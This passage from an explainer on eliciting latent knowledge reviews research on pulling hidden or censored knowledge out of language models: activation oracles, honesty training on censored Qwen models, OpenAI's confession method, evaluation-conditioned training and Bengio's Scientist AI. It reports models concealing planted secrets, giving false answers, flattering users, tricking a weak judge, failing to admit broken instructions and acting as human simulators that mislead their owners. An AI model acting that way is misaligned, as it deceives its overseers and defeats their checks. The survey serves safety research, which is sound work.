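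Such scores can also make an oracle look better than it is. Activations contain much information about the surrounding text, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and then answer as any reader of it would. Researchers call this *text inversion*, and it is close to what ARC's human simulator does. The test with fictional people guards against it, since a name alone contains no facts about its owner. Bauer and colleagues also addressed it in training, by having another model split a piece of written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Together with other changes, this raised the oracles' score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the improved oracles still made things up frequently.

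*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an additional persona inside the model to report what the model knows. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states.

### Censored models

Researchers had put the secrets or errors into all these models. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that nobody had built for an experiment. They used two Qwen3 models from China, which often refuse to answer questions about politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. The same models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts and that their training suppresses that knowledge.

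The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, selected the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately, and used 90 of them for the test. They used other models to collect the true answers. GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers kept a fact if it appeared at least three times and Gemini 3 Flash confirmed it, which produced more than 1,500 facts.

Over ten answers per question, the smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts on its own. After training on examples of general honesty that had nothing to do with China, it revealed 73%. The extra facts must have been in the model already, because the new training data didn't contain them. Simpler methods also helped, including showing the model 16 earlier questions with truthful answers. But much of that effect remained when ordinary chat replaced those examples, so they may have worked mainly by disrupting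 the model's usual censorship. Having the models write the user's side of the conversation, which had worked well for exposing the planted secrets, made these models less honest. No method removed all the false answers.

The researchers also tested ways of detecting a false answer after the model gave it. The best method was to present the answer to the same model as another model's work and ask whether it was accurate. This did almost as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored. A probe came close to this for the smaller model but did worse for the larger one. It was trained on 306 pairs of identical statements, one made after an instruction to be truthful and the other after an instruction to be deceptive, and none of them concerned censorship. Asking a model directly whether its last answer contained errors was less dependable. The smaller model reported errors more often after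 truthful answers than after false ones.

### Paying a model to confess

That smaller model was not trained to confess, but OpenAI has tried training a model to do so. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* describes how, after GPT-5 Thinking answers, a separate message asks it to report whether it followed its instructions and whether it cut corners. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the model is rewarded for this report only on its honesty, and admitting to cheating never counts against it. This arrangement is much like ARC's second head.

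ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* explains that another language model judges whether a confession is honest, so the "true" labels are only as accurate as that model's judgments. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies to confessions as it does to any other answer.

OpenAI designed its tests to tempt the model to misbehave. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases. This figure is less reassuring if the model rarely broke instructions. It would have failed to admit about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of the cases, but 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

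The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that during training, a model became better at tricking a weak judge with its main answers while its confessions became more accurate. Separate rewards can therefore let reports improve even when answers do not, as ARC hoped. But the model was confessing to things it had just done, such as missing a required word count, which a judge can often check in the text. Such confessions are easier to judge than a report about a diamond nobody can see.

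### Telling the model how good its evaluator was

In most of these experiments, researchers look for the truth in a model that others have already trained. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead change the training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, they add a description of the evaluator to every training example, then give the trained model a description of a better evaluator than any described in training. They present this as a possible way to elicit latent knowledge. The vault's owner would label each training scene with how easily its judge could be fooled, and later ask the model for the answer that a judge who is never fooled would approve.

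In the first experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned from political articles that were all slanted and labeled with their slant, such as "strong progressive". The researchers then asked it for articles with the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training. In the second experiment, the model had to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Each training example had a suggestibility score *s* between 0.5 and 1.5. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point and approving it earned *s*, so flattering the user scored higher when *s* was above 1. The researchers then tested the model with *s* set to zero.

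Each experiment had two baselines, one without labels and one with shuffled labels. The table also shows the model before this training.

| Result | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed articles | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Correct verdicts on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |
| Wrong sums approved (false-positive rate) | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |

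Correct labels helped in both experiments, but the political model was still less even-handed than before its training on slanted articles. A related model graded those articles and may have favoured their style. The sums have exact answers, but only six of the nine training runs produced models that learned to use the labels. The other three produced models as sycophantic as the original.

The arithmetic experiment was also easier than the vault problem. If the suggestibility scores were spread evenly, approving a wrong sum earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it. Without labels, training therefore did not push the model to change its verdicts. With labels, about half the examples rewarded the right verdict, and the model only had to extend a trend. If the best tricks always fool the vault's owner, the owner has no such examples for those tricks. The description of a perfect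 judge might then lead the model to imitate the best-informed human it can simulate, who would also miss those tricks.

### Reading the activations or asking

Reading a model's activations has so far seldom been more effective than relying on its answers, though it looks safer because those answers may be false. Text-based techniques did best on the planted secrets. Oracles, the strongest of the activation-reading methods, equalled or beat them on only two of the three kinds of secret. The censored models judged their own answers about as well as an outside model could. The models that had learned about fictional people correctly answered over 80% of open questions about them, while oracles could extract only 14% of the answers. Karvonen and colleagues also found that asking the model worked well for detecting invented facts.

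Written reasoning is also easy to obtain, and Bauer and colleagues note that in many settings it gives the same insight as an oracle. But it is not a complete record. Cywiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and co-authors in which models used leaked information without disclosing it.

Asking may have worked so well because these models hid things only superficially. They had learned both the planted secrets and the denials in a short course of training, and changing the format often got around the denials. Cywiński and colleagues leave open whether the same techniques would work on a model that kept its secrets more robustly. The techniques would not obviously help with a human simulator, which doesn't withhold an answer and would give the same one in any format.

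Probing a model's activations could still provide a useful separate check where its answers are not useful, if the probe's errors have different causes. Mallen and colleagues point out that such a method can help even if it is no more accurate than the model's own answers, as long as the two don't tend to be wrong together.

### The answer key

In all of these experiments, the researchers could count how often a method was right because they had planted the secret, could do the sum, could run the program or could consult another model. The owner of the vault has no such way to check the scenes that matter. If a probe gives "safe" for a plan she can't follow, she can't tell whether it is right.

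An owner without an answer key would be at a disadvantage even before she used a method, because researchers also use the key to choose their settings. Cywiński and colleagues tuned their techniques on secrets they knew. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question for the oracle and kept the better one. Casademunt and colleagues tried ten instructions and every layer of the model for their probe. These choices can greatly affect the results. When Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle on only one type of example, it scored 91% on the user-gender task with the best learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training adjustment) and 65% with the second best. Without a key, an owner could not tell which of the two oracles she had.

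Several designs partly match the owner's position. Mallen and colleagues trained their probe only on easy questions that the model answered truthfully, and their alarm needed no wrong answers. Roger and colleagues trained their tampering probe on scenes that people understand and on cases where the checks disagreed, both of which a real owner could collect. Bauer and colleagues' filter doesn't need to be given the correct answers when it runs because it checks only whether the oracle's answers agree, but an oracle that simulated a human could give the same answer ten times out of ten.

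The experiments by Casademunt and colleagues come closest to the hacked-sensor problem in another respect, because nobody planted the falsehoods and the training data that worked best was unrelated to the subject. But the results could be checked only because another model could supply labels by reporting the same history without concealing it. That source of labels is also unavailable when no other source has the fact.

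The owner could make a partial answer key by staging thefts in her own vault, as the trusted operator does in ARC's proposal, but she would learn only how well a probe detects the tricks that people think of.

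## Would an honest reporter be enough?

Suppose somebody has solved the training problem, so the owner has a reporter that always gives the AI's best guess, and suppose that guess is always correct. Before the AI carries out each plan, she asks whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal afterward, and rejects the plan if the answer is no.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that questions this simple are enough to make even a very powerful AI safe to use. They aim for *narrow elicitation*, which means getting answers to questions people already understand, in cases where the right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening. The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

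Their reason is that keeping people safe is much like guarding the diamond. If AI systems protect people and give them time to become wiser, people can postpone the hard questions about what they want. Borderline cases should rarely matter, because if it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. The owner could likewise reject any plan that made it debatable whether the stone was still a diamond.

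### Questions that do and do not expose a theft

Even for a diamond, the choice of question matters. The table lists the true answers to four questions about five plans, each of which would leave the owner without her diamond.

| What happens under the plan | Does the video show what is in the room? | Is there a diamond on the pedestal? | Is it the stone I put there? | Will my stone still be there in a month? |
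|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the diamond behind a photo | No | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a glass copy | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a cheaper diamond that looks the same | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A thief gets a key and uses it next week | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The vault sells the diamond to someone who leaves it there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first question exposes only the photo. The last exposes all four thefts but not the sale. To catch the sale, the owner would have to ask who will own the diamond.

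Failing to ask a question is more dangerous when the vault searches over plans. The vault now scores each plan on the reporter's answers as well as the video. It can't get a false "yes" from an honest reporter, but it may find a plan that loses the diamond in a way she didn't ask about, while the true answers to all her questions are reassuring. If that plan's video looks slightly better than the others, the vault will choose it.

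A more general approach is to ask why everything looks normal. Christiano and colleagues list other ways a camera might show happy people. For example, it might be pointing at a moving picture, or the figures might be machines built to look human, or real people someone has trained to act happy. In each case, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way.

So the owner could ask why the stone looks the same as it did yesterday. She expects to hear that it is the same stone and nothing has happened to it. If it has been swapped for the glass copy or the cheaper diamond, an honest reporter can't give that answer. Without describing the swap, the reporter would still alarm her by answering "it happened by chance" or "for reasons you wouldn't understand".

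ARC does not expect the reporter to mention every strange cause. If Bob picks a number between 1 and 10 and says 7, a listener expects no explanation beyond chance, so "chance" is an acceptable answer even if tiny machines in Bob's brain made him say it. But if Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, the listener assumes that he knows this. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain, the answer "he learned it at school" would be plainly wrong.

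Asking for causes would not expose the last two plans in the table in time. The stone looks the same for the ordinary reason, that it is still there, both before the thief uses his key and after the sale.

### True answers that leave something out

The owner may also ask a good question and get a true answer that misleads her. If she asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, "yes" can be true even if a thief has the key. The answer is also honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, which covers only questions about the value of a single variable.

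ARC's standard may be stricter. A reporter fails if it gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. A plain "yes" might therefore fail, because most people would prefer "yes, but a thief has the key". But a reporter has to learn from human judgements which details matter. People can mark down the plain "yes" only if they know about the key, so the training problem also applies to omissions.

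Follow-up questions help, especially if the owner asks about the period after the plan as well as the plan itself. She could also ask whether the reporter has left out anything that would change her mind. That question would cover both the key and the sale, but it is no longer narrow, because the answer depends on what she would care about if she knew everything the AI knows. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods in their report could produce a reporter that could answer such questions.

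### Decisions too large for narrow questions

A person can judge whether her next day went well, but not whether a plan will turn out well over a century. Christiano and colleagues suggest that she use narrow answers to choose which of tomorrow's possible versions of herself she would trust to decide. That version would choose another, and so on through a long chain. The AI would predict these choices and take the action that the last person in the chain would prefer. It wouldn't have to know in detail what people far along the chain want, as long as it kept them safe and gained resources for them to use.

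This chain could go wrong without anyone noticing. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer. Five years later, she devotes her time to making paperclips and, looking back, sees nothing wrong. Narrow elicitation would not expose the manipulation, because the advertisement works through causes that she doesn't understand and would treat as chance.

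Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest comparing her with the people she might have become. Suppose she could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and had no preference among them. If 999 of them would leave her uninterested in paperclips, the AI should give little weight to the one that would make her want them. But an unusual outcome can also be the right one. Most possible atmospheres might slowly make people lose their reason, so one that kept them sane would look like the exception. The proposal therefore also favours conditions close to what people are used to. Christiano and colleagues call the general idea their best guess and say that it needs much more work.

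This matters for ARC's larger claim that narrow answers could be enough to guide a powerful AI, but not much for guarding a diamond, because the diamond's owner already knows what she wants.

### How the answer reaches the owner

An honest "no" from the reporter is useless if the owner's screen shows "yes". But the reporter's channel to the owner should be easier to protect than a camera, which has to be in the vault, within reach of thieves and of the machinery that the AI controls. The reporter could run on a separate computer with a copy of the predictor, and it has to send the owner only one word. A digital signature could show that nobody had changed that word.

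It also helps that the owner asks her question before the vault acts, because a plan then can't tamper with the answer about itself. An earlier plan could have tampered with that answer, but she can ask of every plan whether it would change how later answers reach her. If the channel that carries the answers is sound at the start, and she rejects every plan that would corrupt it, the vault's own plans will never corrupt it.

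In practice, small risks add up. If each plan she approves has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the channel without her knowledge, the channel has only about a 37% chance of still being sound after 1,000 plans. She would need a sound channel to begin with, and would have to inspect it from time to time by means that the AI can't affect.

### Why trust the procedure?

An owner who can't check the reporter's answers has to trust the procedure that produced the reporter. She could ask a second AI whether the first is honest, but then she would need a reason to trust the second. To end this regress, she needs evidence that she can judge without taking an AI's word for it.

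The reporter's own assurance can't provide that evidence. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander imagines a person asking an AI whether it is now completely honest. The AI works out what the person is most likely to believe and answers yes.

A long record of correct answers about scenes people understand is also not enough to show that a reporter is honest, because a human simulator would have the same record.

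Three kinds of evidence could do more:

- *Tests on which the two reporters differ.* Staged thefts that would fool the owner can expose a reporter that imitates her, but they cover only tricks that people can think of.
- *Repeated training.* Suppose a procedure produces a dishonest reporter at least 1% of the time. The chance that 300 independent runs would all produce honest ones is then below 5%. If researchers can identify every dishonest reporter, 300 successes are therefore good evidence about systems of that kind, though not about a much more capable one.
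- *An explanation of why the procedure works.* Christiano and colleagues describe a possible "certificate" for an answer, such as proof that it comes from the fastest reporter that answers a wide range of questions well. This would justify trust if the fastest such reporter had to be honest, but their own counterexamples cast doubt on that.

The explanation matters most when an AI knows much more than its testers, because the explanation could give them a reason to expect their test results to hold in cases they can't check.

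### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, doubts that they would carry over. In 2022, he described a "sharp left turn", in which an AI quickly becomes capable in many new areas while the training that kept it aligned with human aims becomes less effective. Alexander quotes his two objections to ARC's plan.

First, new abilities may not come from gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a network's numbers during training. Soares compares this to human technology, which grew suddenly through culture rather than through changes in human genes. If an AI learns through its own process, its trainers may have no quick way to correct what it has learned.

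The second is that the AI may develop concepts the reporter can't interpret. Soares imagines scientists who scan the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learn to decode what the animals see. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists' tools can no longer interpret its thoughts. A reporter that could keep up would have to be very capable itself, and its owner would need a way to keep it honest through the same sudden change.

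ARC had already considered a version of the first objection. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that trains a smaller model while it runs. To report what the smaller model has learned, the reporter would have to train an inner reporter, and it might train an inner human simulator instead. The outer reporter could perhaps identify the inner model so that people could question it directly, or supply a certificate for its answers. Christiano and colleagues could not tell whether this problem would be easy once they had solved the simpler one or would contain most of the difficulty.

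A defender of ARC's approach can answer the second objection by saying that the reporter develops alongside the predictor, so it doesn't have to decode a finished alien mind from outside. At each training step, the task is to find a good reporter given a good one from the step before. The defender can also ask what computation makes the AI more capable in new situations. If it is a causal model that remains accurate, or a longer chain of valid deductions, researchers can examine whether translation would keep working too. Soares doesn't describe a particular computation for which translation would fail.

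Critics reply that the hardest part of a problem may be the part nobody can yet describe precisely. They may be right, but that doesn't show that a sudden change is likely or that every reporter would fail. Soares's objections do show that a reporter trained alongside one version of an AI gives little assurance about abilities the AI later gains by other means. The owner could retrain and retest the reporter after each gain, if she notices it and can pause the vault in the meantime.

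ARC was still hopeful in April 2022. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the original report, put the chance of a full worst-case solution at "maybe 1/3rd". After about nine months of work, he thought ARC had mostly ruled out solving the problem with a simple trick but had found no fundamental obstacle. ARC has since changed its approach, so his estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

### An AI built only to explain and predict

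Another response is to design the whole AI to be honest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain its data and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories and weigh them by their simplicity and fit to the data. The other would use those theories to calculate the probability that a statement is true. People could use the system as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's plan is to cause harm and blocks the plan if the risk is too high.

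The design separates "someone wrote X" from "X is true". Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be safe or gone. The guard always writes "the diamond is safe" when it is, but when it's gone, hacked cameras lead him to write the same thing 80% of the time. A model that predicts his text should give the sentence a probability of 90%. Once he has written it, the probability that the diamond is safe is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%. The Scientist AI would treat the diamond's safety as one possible cause of the sentence, alongside others such as the guard's intentions.

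*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a formal safety argument. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody rewards or selects it for what happens after people use its answers, so training gives it no direct incentive to please users or steer events. A guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the odds of harm too far above what they would be with no answer. For example, if the risk of harm is 1% without an answer and 5% with one, the answer makes the odds about five times as high.

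Their main theorem has the form:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

The theorem groups predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* and *C* are small but do not measure them. They think *R* is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors, which a random predictor is very unlikely to make.

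That argument is less convincing for a human simulator, because a single simple rule, "report what people would believe", could produce all the coordinated errors. Training might also teach this rule by accident, since most of the data records what people have said. The guard's sentence depends directly on what he believes about the diamond and only indirectly on where it is, so a variable labelled "the diamond is safe" might represent his belief instead of the fact. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually give the simpler explanation, because one fact can explain many people's statements, but they acknowledge that this needs testing.

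Friedl and colleagues remark that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI, so an AI without goals isn't necessarily honest. Their impossibility theorem assumes that training can't distinguish an honest AI from an equally successful simulator. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal may have an answer to this, because Bengio and colleagues want a training objective with only one best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. It isn't known whether a real system would get close enough to that solution, or whether its variables would mean what their labels suggest.

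The 2026 paper acknowledges that the design does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the predictor might have internal representations that it can't put into words. The paper argues that a dangerous hidden process would have to show up in the system's explanations or produce a pattern of errors that the theorem shows is unlikely. But the theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it measures danger by what the data imply, even though those implications may be wrong. It also gives little assurance against losing a diamond through one small error.

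Nobody can yet test the full design, because the 2026 paper specifies what the step that sorts claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished method for it. The design also requires that no adversary has selected the observations in the training data. A vault owner could meet that condition by using records from before any thief or AI had access to her sensors, but in Alexander's Security Hell she could never be sure she had met it.
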